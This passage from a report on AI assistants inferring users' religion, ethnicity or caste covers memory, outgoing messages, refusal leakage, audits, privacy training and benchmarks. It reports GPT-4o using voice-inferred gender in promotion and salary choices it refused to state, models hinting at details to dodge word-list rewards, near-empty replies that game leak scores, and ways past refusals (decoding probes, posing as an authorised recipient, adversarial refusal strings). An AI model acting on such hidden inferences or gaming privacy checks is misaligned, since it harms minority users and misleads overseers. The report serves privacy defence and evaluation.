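The researchers then told participants what the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Only 28% of their rewrites stopped the model from inferring the attribute, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Most people paraphrased, which often left the cue in place. One comment came from a taxi driver who felt that people respected him more for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving them rides, and the model still inferred the job. Replacing a detail with something vaguer worked much more often than paraphrasing.

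Wang and colleagues did not test religion or ethnicity. People may find some clues to these easier to notice, such as a mention of Friday prayers, and others harder, such as their word for "aunt". But if users can rarely block an inference even after someone has told them about it, advising them to be careful what they type won't protect them, let alone their relatives, so the assistant has to provide most of the protection.

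### Mentioning a guess to the user

An assistant that tells users what it has guessed about them gives them a chance to correct it. But hearing the guess can be an unpleasant surprise, and it may prompt users to confirm something that the assistant then stores as fact. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a compromise for a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's data in other Google apps, such as Gmail and Google Photos. Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss that data if the user asks. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* repeats this rule and lists search queries and YouTube history among the data the feature might use. People's YouTube searches can include many prayers and hymns, which may suggest their religion.

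OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a broader guideline against unprompted personal comments, such as adding a compliment on the user's style to a weather forecast. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and the context of a conversation can override them.

Both rules point to a sensible norm. The assistant shouldn't volunteer a guess about someone's group, but if the user asks what it has inferred, it should answer honestly, explain which details led to the guess and say how uncertain it is. But the person asking may not be the user. Indian police took Nazimuddin Sheikh's phone before they expelled him, and an officer holding an unlocked phone could ask the assistant about the owner's religion. An app could require a password before it answers questions about the user's profile, as banking apps do before a payment.

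### What belongs in memory

Stored facts, including sensitive ones, can be very useful. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) gives an example from Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalisation at OpenAI. A nurse had suggested four vaccinations for a trip. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

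OpenAI's public rule against proactively remembering such facts seems to have loosened. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which announced the memory feature in 2024, introduced the rule, and its *Your Year with ChatGPT* repeats it. But Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports that the company's current guidance is that sensitive information may appear in memory if users share it, which is a much lower bar than asking ChatGPT to remember it.

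Neither version clearly covers the warehouse worker, who never shared his religion. His notes would contain only a schedule and a recipe. A better rule would depend on what a note reveals when combined with the others and how long anyone will need it. Some of the participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted this kind of limit. One suggested that the system should forget an inference after the chat it was used for, and another complained that it treated a single mention as a "core memory".

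The assistant could delete the user's need to be home by sunset next month once that month ends. It has no reason to keep the gelatine request unless he makes it again, since the request was for a class of children who may have all sorts of diets. It should store the name of a group only if the user asks it to, as a rabbi who wants weekly help with sermons might.

Users also need a way to delete a note. ChatGPT's newer memory page has a button labelled "Don't mention this again", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Judging by the label, the button stops ChatGPT from bringing up the note in future conversations, which would not help if an agency later obtained the records.

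### Messages to other people

An assistant should be most careful when it sends a message to someone else, because nobody can take the message back. OpenAI tells its models to consider whether a recipient is trustworthy, and whether a disclosure is reasonable and within the scope of the user's request. If a message doesn't make clear what the assistant may share, the assistant should treat the content as confidential. It must not reveal protected content, even in paraphrased forms "that could enable reconstruction". OpenAI's examples mostly concern hidden instructions from businesses, but its definition also covers private content from users. If an assistant were booking a hotel, the rule would forbid many disclosures from which the hotel could infer private information.

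The obvious norm is to include only what the recipient needs, which would exclude the unneeded accommodations that models added in InferPriv. But sometimes the recipient needs the reason for a request as well as the request itself. In the United States, employers must accommodate religious practice unless it would cause substantial hardship. If a message hides a worker's religion and mentions only a preference for different shifts, the manager may not realise that this duty applies and could refuse the request.

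A user who wants help asking his employer for different hours should decide for himself whether to give a reason. The assistant can leave the reason out of its draft and mention that he is free to add one, since employers sometimes have to make allowances for health, family or religion. If it includes the same note for anyone who asks to change their hours, the note reveals nothing about what it has guessed.

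### Requests to classify someone else

OpenAI's rules conflict when a user asks about other people. OpenAI forbids its models from providing private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and no user or business can override this. Under another rule of the same rank, models should translate, summarise or classify text that a user supplies, on request. In one example, the assistant turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, because the user already has them.

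Suppose a user uploads an electoral roll and asks for a column with each voter's religion. The request looks like classification, but the exception allows only material drawn from the user's own text. The roll doesn't state anyone's religion, so the privacy rule should apply. OpenAI gives no example like this, so a model could plausibly apply either the privacy rule or the exception.

OpenAI once had a more specific rule for voices. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o described training the model to refuse questions about a speaker's race, religion or intelligence, because the sound of a voice cannot settle them. The model could answer questions about accent cautiously, such as by saying that someone sounded British. This rule would have stopped the model from saying whether a speaker was Muslim, but not from identifying the accent, which is the evidence that Maharashtra wants its speech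 tool to detect. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The *Model Spec* now covers such questions with general rules on privacy and personal comments, and does not appear to repeat the distinction between religion and accent.

Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document that describes how Claude should behave, recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response to all of them. Most people who ask where the surname Paswan comes from are curious, and the answer is in standard reference works. Someone who uploads 50,000 names with addresses and asks for each person's caste might be a researcher, but even one malicious user making that request could do enormous harm.

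The assistant should explain what names generally indicate, but refuse to label identifiable private people by religion, ethnicity, caste or clan. A user could apply the general facts to a neighbour alone, but doing that for a whole city takes months. Someone determined could run a small classifier instead, so refusal only makes the labelling harder and less accurate.

### What an audit needs

A refusal this strict would also hinder people looking for discrimination. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice brought a case against Ally, a large car lender. Ally set a base interest rate according to each borrower's credit risk, and dealers could add a markup. The regulators wanted to know whether dealers added more for minority customers, but US law generally stops lenders from asking car buyers about race, so the loan files did not record it.

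The regulators used BISG to estimate the probability that each borrower was Black, Hispanic or Asian, then put these probabilities straight into their statistical models, so they never had to assign any borrower to a group. They concluded that dealers had charged Black borrowers about 0.29 percentage points more than similar White ones, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 points more. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty, without admitting the findings.

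The invented town shows how unreliable guesses can reveal such a gap. Suppose everyone there has a car loan, and dealers add 1.3 points for members of the minority and 1.0 for everyone else. The classifier flags 4,640 people, of whom 36.6% are members. Their average markup is 1.11 points. Among the people it doesn't flag, only 0.3% are members, and the average is almost exactly 1.0. A simple comparison therefore finds a gap of 0.11, about a third of the real one. An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct this:

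true gap = measured gap ÷ difference in member share = 0.109 ÷ 0.363 ≈ 0.30

The correction assumes that dealers treat wrongly flagged people like other non-members. If dealers instead overcharge anyone with a certain kind of name or address, the wrongly flagged neighbours pay 1.3 points too. The measured gap rises to 0.30, and the same correction turns it into 0.82, nearly three times the real difference. Critics in the car finance industry argued that BISG exaggerated disparities, and this is one way a proxy can do that. The neighbours have still paid too much, but the auditor has misjudged how much of the overcharging depends on membership.

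Voter rolls need similar checks. Wisconsin's voter file doesn't record race, so Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) estimated it in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* for a list of voters whom officials suspected of having moved. Minority voters on the list were about twice as likely as White ones to vote using their registered address, which suggested that the list was wrong about them more often. An audit like this could show whether West Bengal's tool for finding "logical discrepancies" mainly flags Muslims.

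Auditors don't need to publish a list of names or a map for any of these audits. They need one figure for the whole file, the difference in how the two groups fared, and can delete the individual estimates afterwards. An assistant could therefore help to design an audit and write the formulas, while the labelling takes place under an agreement that controls who sees the data. The assistant shouldn't provide labels for named people just because a user claims to be an auditor, since anyone can make that claim.

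An estimate that is good enough to measure a gap between groups may be a poor basis for deciding which individuals to compensate. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that Ally borrowers would receive payment automatically if their estimated probability of belonging to a minority was at least 95%, while those between 50% and 95% had to confirm that they qualified.

### Silence that gives the answer away

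If a developer makes the assistant refuse only when the answer would expose someone in a threatened group, the refusal itself can expose that person. Suppose that, when asked about residents of the invented town, the assistant refuses for 85% of members and 3% of everyone else, and answers normally otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the probability that the person is a member from 2% to 37%. The classifier's label would raise it by the same amount, because the assistant refuses for the same people the classifier labels as members.

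The general rule, in terms of odds, is:

odds after a refusal = odds before × (refusal rate for members ÷ refusal rate for others)

A refusal reveals nothing about membership only if the assistant refuses at the same rate for members and non-members. Extra refusals for non-members help, but many are needed. To keep the probability that a refusal concerns a member below 5% while still refusing for 85% of members, the assistant would have to refuse for about 33% of non-members, or more than 32,000 people. Even then, two independent refusals about the same person would raise the probability that the person is a member to about 12%.

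The assistant should decide whether to answer based on the question alone, before it considers what the answer would be. OpenAI applies this principle to phone numbers. If a user demands a yes or no on whether a private person's number starts with a 5, the assistant must decline, because either answer could disclose something. The same should hold for "Is he a Muslim?", whether the name is Khan or Smith. If the assistant answered "no" for Smith but declined for Khan, the refusal would imply "yes."

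The wording of a refusal also has to be the same for every name. If the assistant gives a short refusal for most names but adds a paragraph on the dangers of religious profiling for Muslim ones, the added paragraph is a cue to the person's religion. Ordinary messages can have the same problem. If an assistant usually includes reasons in the requests it drafts, such as a football practice or a dental appointment, but leaves out religious ones, managers could learn that a request without a reason often comes from a religious minority. The assistant can avoid this by leaving reasons out of everyone's drafts unless the user wants them included.

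Developers can still set stricter rules for some questions or places. An assistant might refuse all requests to infer a private person's caste, or all requests to sort people by ethnicity in a country at war. Such a rule reveals that the subject is dangerous there, which people usually know already, but nothing about any one person.

### Individuals and groups in the written rules

The major developers have rules that protect groups and rules that protect privacy, but few that protect the privacy of groups. OpenAI bars any use of its models for genocide, persecution or mass surveillance, and for "targeted or scaled exclusion". It also prohibits hateful content about protected groups. Its privacy commitment, however, is to safeguard the privacy of individuals. OpenAI has updated the *Model Spec* twice since the October 2025 version and did not mention privacy in its summaries of the changes.

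Anthropic's constitution likewise lists individual privacy and the protection of vulnerable groups as separate values for Claude to weigh. The company's usage policy prohibits customers from using biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as race or religious belief. This closely follows the ban in the EU's AI Act, and neither covers inferences from names or typed text. Google's rule about proactive assumptions concerns the user's own sensitive data.

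A request to make a register of Muslims for a hostile government would break several of these rules. A request that never mentions persecution, such as one for a map of where people with certain surnames live, is a harder case. It names nobody, so a rule about individuals may not apply, and it expresses no hatred. A short additional rule would cover this case by saying that the assistant should consider whether its output would help someone find the members of a religion, ethnicity, caste or clan, even if it identifies none of them. The rule would need an exception for published statistics, or the assistant could no longer explain a census.

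### The warehouse worker's three requests

For the message to his manager, the assistant could write: "Could I work early shifts next month and finish at 12.30 on Fridays? I'm happy to make up the hours on other days." The draft doesn't mention sunset or when he would be free again on Friday, and many people want to finish early before the weekend. With this wording, though, he gives up any Friday hours he could have worked after two. The assistant should tell him this, mention that he could give a reason, and let him decide. The manager may still guess his religion from his name and from the request covering only one month.

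The marshmallow recipe can use agar, a setting agent made from seaweed, with vanilla sugar for flavour. The assistant needn't call it halal or ask who the recipe is for. It could mention common allergens, as it should for any class party.

A cream cake will survive a walk of two streets in warm weather, as long as it goes into the fridge on arrival. The bakery and the brother's address don't affect the answer, so the assistant shouldn't store either. The conversation's title should be something like "Message about shifts", because more people may see it than anything he has typed.

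## How refusal and abstention can be trained

A developer can write an ideal reply to each of the warehouse worker's requests, but an assistant receives millions of requests that nobody has planned for, so training has to turn a limited number of examples into a general habit. Developers usually start with written examples, then move on to comparisons between replies and automatic scoring.

### Examples, preferences and rewards

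In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good replies to a set of requests, and training makes each word of those replies more probable. The examples show what a good reply looks like, but not what would have made it bad. *It Takes Two* (2026), a paper from the Korean university KAIST, adds that good replies are expensive to produce. A model trained on others' replies may also make mistakes once its own wording departs from them.

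Preference pairs show the model a worse reply next to a better one. Suppose the warehouse worker asks an assistant to email his dentist and move Friday's one o'clock appointment to Monday or Tuesday. The assistant's memory says that he is never free at Friday lunchtime and has to be home by sunset next month. The better reply is "Could I move my appointment from Friday at 1 pm to Monday or Tuesday?" The worse reply starts with the same sentence and adds "I'm never free at Friday lunchtime, and next month I have to be home by sunset." Either would get the appointment moved, but the longer one also gives the receptionist good evidence of his religion.

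A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy from before this training. It increases the following quantity:

ln(new ÷ old probability of the better reply) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the worse reply)

The shared first sentence contributes equally to both terms and cancels out, so training acts only on whether the model ends the message there or goes on to explain.

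From this pair alone, the model might learn that shorter replies are better, or that religion never belongs in a message. The developer needs other pairs to prevent this. If the worker asks the assistant to tell a caterer that he eats only halal meat, the better reply has to include the word "halal". And if another user can't make Friday because of football practice, the better reply should leave out the reason too, because otherwise a missing reason would become a sign of religion.

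In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used a rule based on which details a message needs:

reward = share of the necessary details included − share of the inappropriate details included

The message to the dentist needs two details, the current appointment and the days that would suit. The two notes about Friday lunchtimes and sunset are inappropriate. The better reply scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the worse one scores 1 − 1 = 0. The model writes several replies to each request, and training makes those that score above their average more probable.

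A reply containing only "Please call me" would also score 0, because it includes none of the four details. The rule therefore gives a useless message the same score as one that completes the task but reveals too much. The score also depends on how the developer lists the details, because the rule searches the reply for particular words. If the list of inappropriate details contained only "Muslim" and "Friday prayers", the reply about sunset would get full marks. That could train a model to hint at a detail instead of naming it, which GPT-6.1 Sol already did in a fifth of InferPriv's cases under the privacy prompt.

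### Results of training on contextual integrity

Lan et al. trained four models on only about 700 artificial examples, then tested them on PrivacyLens, in which an AI agent reads material such as emails and then sends a message or takes another action. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, written by the researchers, reports that the leak rate fell by 17 to 19 percentage points for three of the models, including from 50.3% to 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.1 8B leaked in about 18% of cases before and after training. Helpfulness scores barely changed. Instructing the untrained models to think about privacy before replying was less reliable. It reduced leaks from Mistral 7B further than training did, but cut that model's helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17 on a three-point scale.

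*It Takes Two* tries to avoid the problem of a single score. The researchers tell a model which details a message should include and which it should leave out, and the model writes a reason for each decision. They then give one copy of the model the reasons for including details and another copy the reasons for withholding them. Training moves the model towards wording to which both copies assign a high probability. For the small model Qwen3-4B, this method raised the share of replies that contained every necessary detail and no inappropriate one from 26.0% to 57.3%, while the reward used by Lan et al. raised it only to 26.9%. The new method scored higher on this measure for all seven models in the study.

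The new method also helped on CIMemories, a test of assistants with persistent memory. After 48 tasks, a version of Qwen3-4B had wrongly revealed about 26% of the private details at least once. The figure was about 21% with the reward from Lan et al. and stayed below 5% with the new method.

These studies used models or word lists to decide what counts as a leak, while *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used human judgments. Its 599 annotators compared 1,350 pairs of messages written by AI agents. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, chose the better one and explained why. Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78% of the time, so people often disagree about what a message should contain.

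Tamber and colleagues then trained small models with different rewards. The results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B show how easily a model can reduce leaks by leaving out useful information:

| Share of replies (%) | Leaked | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| Reward based on matching words | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| Reward from a model trained on the annotators' judgements | 27.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 |
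| Reward from a model shown the judgements on the same request | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 23.3 | 18.3 | 63.2 |

The most successful reward came from a model that was given people's comments on two other replies to the same request. With this method, people have to judge replies to every request used in training. The researchers also had to penalise very short replies, because a nearly empty message is an easy way to avoid leaks.

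The table counts all kinds of sensitive information together, so we can't tell from it how well the training protected religion or ethnicity. But people can mark a hint about sunset as a leak even if it contains no forbidden word, so their judgements are a better basis for training against hints than a word list. A developer could also have a second model play the recipient, as InferPriv does, and subtract points whenever it guesses the user's religion.

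*PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained groups of cooperating agents on preferences and reduced leakage rates by up to 12.32% with comparable helpfulness. Tamber and colleagues object that this method, too, relies on model-generated lists of sensitive items.

Later training can undo these gains. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 3,000 ordinary office tasks. In one version of the data, the assistant asked permission before using emails or files from elsewhere, and in the other it decided for itself what was relevant. Neither version contained a privacy violation. Models trained to ask permission lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens, while those trained to decide for themselves lost 70.2% on average.

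Real datasets had a smaller effect. GPT-4o mini lost 24.3% of its accuracy after training on empathetic conversations and 17.1% after training on customer support. Its scores on a standard test of harmful behaviour barely changed, so a business that fine-tuned a model for its helpline could undo the privacy training without noticing.

### What a refusal leaves in place

Trained refusal can work very well on the exact question it targets. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, which could process the sound of a voice directly. GPT-4o refused every request to identify the speaker's gender, across 43 artificial voices and three plainly worded versions of the question. It also refused every plainly worded question about the ethnicity of recorded speakers from seven ethnic categories.

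The researchers then asked GPT-4o whether to promote a construction worker. Each voice said the same sentence: "I consider myself a great construction worker." GPT-4o recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. For a makeup salesperson, a job more often associated with women, the figures were 45% and 26%. When the instructions set a different minimum salary for men and women, GPT-4o's offer matched the speaker's gender for 42 of the 43 voices.

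The effect did not appear in every test. GPT-4o suggested carpentry instead of housekeeping to 75% of the male voices and 70% of the female ones, and it rated all 43 voices as confident. With so few voices, chance could also explain part of the gap in promotions. But the salary test leaves little doubt that GPT-4o could still use a trait it had refused to name when asked directly.

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) looked for refused information inside three small models. They chose questions that the models tended to refuse, such as what the average IQ is in a country or an occupation. Researchers can usually get around a trained refusal, and Shrivastava and Holtzman did so to obtain numbers they could compare with the models' internal activations, the values a model computes as it reads.

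To record these activations, they gave each model a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts the refused number from a weighted sum of the activations. For countries' average IQ, the probe's predictions correlated with the models' answers at above 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some probes fitted to a model before its refusal training also worked on it afterwards, so the training had left that part of its internal state largely intact.

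The probe's predictions also matched some of the models' choices about which of two occupations ranked higher. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model may use the information in other answers. The numbers reflect the models' associations, not facts about countries or jobs. The probes did much worse on politicians and invented names, and the study did not test guesses about users, so it does not show that a model forms a guess that a probe can read about the religion of everyone whose name it sees.

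Refusal training is unlikely to remove an association, because it scores only what the model writes. The model can score well by recognising a forbidden question and declining to answer it, without forgetting anything. Forgetting would also lower its scores on harmless requests that need the same knowledge. So even if a model refuses to name someone's religion, the association it would have used to answer can still affect its other answers.

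Longer reasoning doesn't solve this either. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that when models reasoned for longer, they gave more cautious final answers but put more private data into the reasoning itself.

For speech, He and colleagues suggest keeping unnecessary information away from the model. A separate program can transcribe the recording so the assistant receives only the words. In the promotion test, every voice would then have produced the same text, so the gap could not have arisen. This doesn't work for typed cues, because the words that reveal a user's religion are often the ones the assistant needs.

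### How far abstention carries over

A developer can't write training pairs for every caste, clan and sect, so abstention has to carry over from the groups in the training data to other groups. No study described here has tested whether it does. The closest evidence comes from training models to say they can't answer questions that have no known answer.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, estimated which fine-tuning examples most influenced whether a model abstained. One example paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" with a confident answer. The researchers selected 2.5% of the examples and replaced each reply with an admission that the model could not answer. All four models in the study then abstained more often on new unanswerable questions. Rewriting the selected examples had a much larger effect than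 rewriting random ones. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

A developer who finds a training reply that casually guesses someone's caste may therefore do better to rewrite it than to delete it. The changes stayed concentrated on the behaviour the researchers had targeted. This helps avoid over-refusal, but it also suggests that a model trained not to guess religion from names might still guess caste from occupations. Earlier work that Luo and colleagues review found that abstention transfers poorly between subjects and that further fine-tuning can erode it.

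Training a model to withhold private inferences may be harder than training it to abstain when it is uncertain. A model can detect that it has no good answer to an unanswerable question, but its guess about the warehouse worker's religion is probably right. It has to withhold that guess because of the harm it could cause, and training on a list of forbidden questions doesn't teach that reason.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared training on cases with training on reasons. Training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

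*It Takes Two* reports a similar result for privacy. When the researchers replaced the written reasons with a bare list of allowed and forbidden details, the share of fully successful replies from Qwen3-4B fell from 57.3% to 45.2%. Both results support teaching an assistant why a list of a minority's members is dangerous, for example by training it to advise a council officer who has been asked to compile one. Neither result shows that the assistant would apply the lesson to a group its training never mentioned, though the PrivacyLens results do show that training on messages carries over to other tests of messages.

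### Filters, checks and rewriters

Developers can also control a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. The simplest way is to put a privacy instruction in the prompt. CIMemories found such instructions too crude, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), because models tended to share everything or nothing. GPT-5's rate of wrongly revealed details rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, and reached 25.1% when the same prompts ran five times.

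Tamber and colleagues got better results. A privacy prompt raised the share of fully successful replies by 3.7 to 10.6 percentage points for all six commercial models they tested, but three of the six also left out necessary information more often. The prompt made little difference for the small untrained models.

A memory filter selects the notes relevant to a task before the assistant sees them. Tamber and colleagues cite AirGapAgent, a 2024 system that filters user data this way. For the email to the dentist, a filter could pass on the appointment and the suitable days but hold back the notes about Friday and sunset, so the assistant could not hint at them. But the filter has to catch notes that are innocuous separately but revealing together, and if it removes too much, the assistant can't warn a user with diabetes about fasting. Removing forbidden details also doesn't guarantee that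 the message will include all the necessary ones. In *It Takes Two*, a model given only the allowed details included fewer of the necessary ones than the combined model copies that had been given the reasons.

A check that runs before a message is sent is easier to evaluate. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker describes each piece of information in a planned message by the five parameters of contextual integrity, then decides whether to allow or withhold it. On PrivacyLens, it reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% without retraining, and Microsoft reports that the agent could still complete its tasks. PrivacyChecker did less well on complicated tasks. When OpenAI's o3 used three live tools, it leaked in 16.7% of cases with PrivacyChecker, compared with 28.6% with an ordinary privacy prompt.

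Other systems give the job to additional models. *1-2-3 Check* (2025) divides the check among several agents, which reduced GPT-4o's leaks by 18% on one test and 19% on another. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a small second model to advise the agent at each step and trains that model on cases where the agent failed. *Need to Know* (2026) trains a model to rewrite a user's request before it goes to an outside AI service. A similar rewriter for outgoing messages could turn "home by sunset" into a clock time. Each of these systems adds computing time, and the additional model needs access to the private information.

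Users can rewrite their own text before anyone else sees it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this called TRACE-RPS. The first part, TRACE, identifies the words that contribute most to a model's guess, has a model explain the guess step by step, and rewrites the text to break that chain of reasoning. On artificial comments, it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing personal attributes from 71.2% to 26.7%. An earlier rewriter by Staab and colleagues reduced it slightly further, to 25.7%, but TRACE did better in most of the other comparisons.

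Results varied widely by attribute. When Llama 2 13B made the guesses, TRACE reduced its accuracy from 83.8% to 15.0% for place of birth, but only from 79.3% to 52.8% for gender. Yan and colleagues explain that rewriting protects less when an attribute has few possible values, because a model can still guess. Religion was not among the eight attributes, but rewriting may also protect it less in a town with only two or three main faiths.

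The second part, RPS, adds a string of text that makes a model likely to refuse to infer the writer's attributes, though a human reader would ignore it. Together, the two parts reduced accuracy on most open models from around 50% to below 5%. If the attacker guessed at random after each refusal, the success rate was still about 13% to 16%. Finding the string can take up to 10,000 attempts and requires access to the model's word probabilities, so the researchers could not use RPS against GPT-4o or Gemini.

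Rewriting also has drawbacks for the user. TRACE's rewrites scored 81% with GPT-3.5 and 87% with GPT-4o for preserving the original's meaning and readability without adding false details. Someone who hides the fast from an assistant also can't get advice about fasting.

Most of these methods reach only some of the six acts that need norms, which are forming a guess, using it, mentioning it, storing it, passing it on and labelling other people:

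| Method | Acts it can affect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Mentioning a guess when asked; labelling other people | The guess can still influence other answers |
| Training on contextual integrity | Passing on | Messages may lack necessary details, and later training can undo it |
| Memory filter | Forming, using, mentioning and passing on guesses based on old notes | The assistant may miss something important |
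| Check or rewriter for outgoing messages | Passing on | Extra computing for every message |
| Rewriting by the user | All six, but only for the user's own text | Less precise text and less useful help |

Of these methods, only the user's own rewriting controls what the assistant stores. Developers could also use preference pairs to teach the assistant what to store. After the email to the dentist, for example, "Dental appointment moved to Monday" would be a better note than "Never free at Friday lunchtime". *It Takes Two* evaluates only final replies and leaves possible leaks through memory updates to future work.

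## How to test whether a group is protected

A developer who has trained an assistant to keep quiet about religion or caste needs to know whether the training worked, and whether it protects a small sect as well as a large religion. Existing tests can't show this because they mostly examine one user at a time.

### What existing tests measure

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the memory of five commercial assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers invented two users with 83 personal attributes each and had them mention these attributes in ordinary conversations. The researchers then tried to extract each attribute, for example by claiming to be an authorised recipient in a hurry.

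With all memory switched on, the assistants withheld the attribute in 69.5% of responses but seldom gave privacy or policy as the reason. These explicit refusals were most common for identifiers such as passport numbers (31.3%) and rare for preferences (4.8%). Only Gemini sent emails by itself in these tests, and in 31.9% of attempts its email gave the recipient an attribute that nobody had mentioned in that conversation.

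A high rate of withholding may mean only that an assistant has little to withhold. When the researchers deleted the chat histories but kept the saved memories, Claude withheld 87.3% of the time and ChatGPT 59.3%. But Claude had stored only 31.3% of the attributes, compared with 80.7% for ChatGPT. Jarin and colleagues give a similar warning about the 85.8% they measured after deleting everything. The audit also can't show how well the assistants protect a religious or ethnic group, because it counts religion and ethnicity as demographics, along with age and language, and gives no separate refusal rate for them. Two invented users are also far too few to compare communities.

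Refusals can vary widely with the subject and the language. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 models that can interpret images, using pictures such as identity cards and medical reports. They asked the models to read out private details in some of the questions. They classed religious belief as a "social attribute", along with details such as hobbies and phone numbers.

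| Questions refused (%) | Identity documents, English | Identity documents, Chinese | Social attributes, English | Social attributes, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

A test in English is weak evidence of how a model will treat someone who writes in Bengali, since GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese and GPT-5 more often in English. Refusals can also hide what a model can work out. On tasks that required linking scattered facts to one of 40 invented people, GPT-5 scored only 46% overall but 91% on the questions it answered, so anyone who got around its refusals would have a very capable tool.

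Data for testing inferences from written text is scarce, because publishing real people's posts with their private attributes would expose them. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynthPAI, which contains 7,823 Reddit-style comments by 300 invented people. Human readers could barely tell the comments from real ones. The labels cover the same eight attributes as Staab and colleagues' earlier study, so they leave out religion, ethnicity and caste.

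CIMemories tests which personal details an assistant passes on to others. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten invented users an average of 147 attributes and had models write to recipients such as landlords and employers. They counted an attribute as a violation if any of the model's five replies to any task revealed it inappropriately. They also measured completeness, the share of necessary details that a message included. GPT-4o had the fewest violations, at 14.8%, but its completeness was only 43.9%. Qwen-3 32B reached 57.6% completeness but wrongly revealed 69.1% of the attributes. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used a different benchmark for its main experiments, partly because the published version of CIMemories is missing many labels.

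Two tests from October 2026 examine details that are revealing only in combination. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) spread clues to a sensitive fact over several conversations, none of which revealed it alone. Across six memory systems, a small model unnecessarily stated the complete fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of 288 cases. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests whether privacy tools can find sets of two to four weak cues that together reveal something like the sender's health or nationality. Its term "groups" refers to these sets of cues, not to groups of people.

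No published benchmark appears to measure how much an assistant's outputs for many users expose a group. *PiSAs* (2026) tests systems with several users, but it scores whether one user's information reaches another user who should not see it.

### Four measures

A test of group protection could use pairs of invented users who make the same requests and differ only in the cues to their group. For example, both might want a birthday message for an aunt, whom the Muslim user calls *khala* and the Hindu user calls *mashi*. Testers could then take four measurements, none of which is enough by itself:

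| Measure | What testers count | A bad assistant that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Replies that needlessly name the group of the user or another private person | One that asks for "halal meals and a quiet place to pray" |
| Inference | How often a recipient can guess the group from a reply | One that writes "Please call me" whatever the request |
| Equal treatment | Differences between paired users in how good and how open the answers are | One that tells every recipient every user's religion |
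| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the assistant declines or fails to complete | One that adds a religion column to any electoral roll |

Each of these assistants would fail at least one of the other measures. The one that writes the request for halal meals would fail on inference, and the one that writes the empty message would fail on over-refusal, because it doesn't complete the task. The last two would fail on naming. Testers should therefore set a limit for each measure instead of averaging the scores, because in an average a very good naming score could offset a terrible over-refusal score.

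To measure inference, testers can subtract the guesses a recipient makes based on control replies, as InferPriv does. InferPriv counts only correct guesses, but a test for groups should also count wrong ones, since a false label can be just as dangerous.

Two users can be treated equally and still get different answers, since a good list of butchers for one may be useless to the other. Testers can ask judges how well each answer serves the user who asked. They should also check whether the assistant is equally open with both users when they ask about their own community's history or what the assistant has inferred about them. In comparisons where the group shouldn't matter, testers can replace words that reveal it, such as *khala*, with neutral ones, such as "aunt", before judges see the answers, so that they don't mark down one user's answer out of prejudice.

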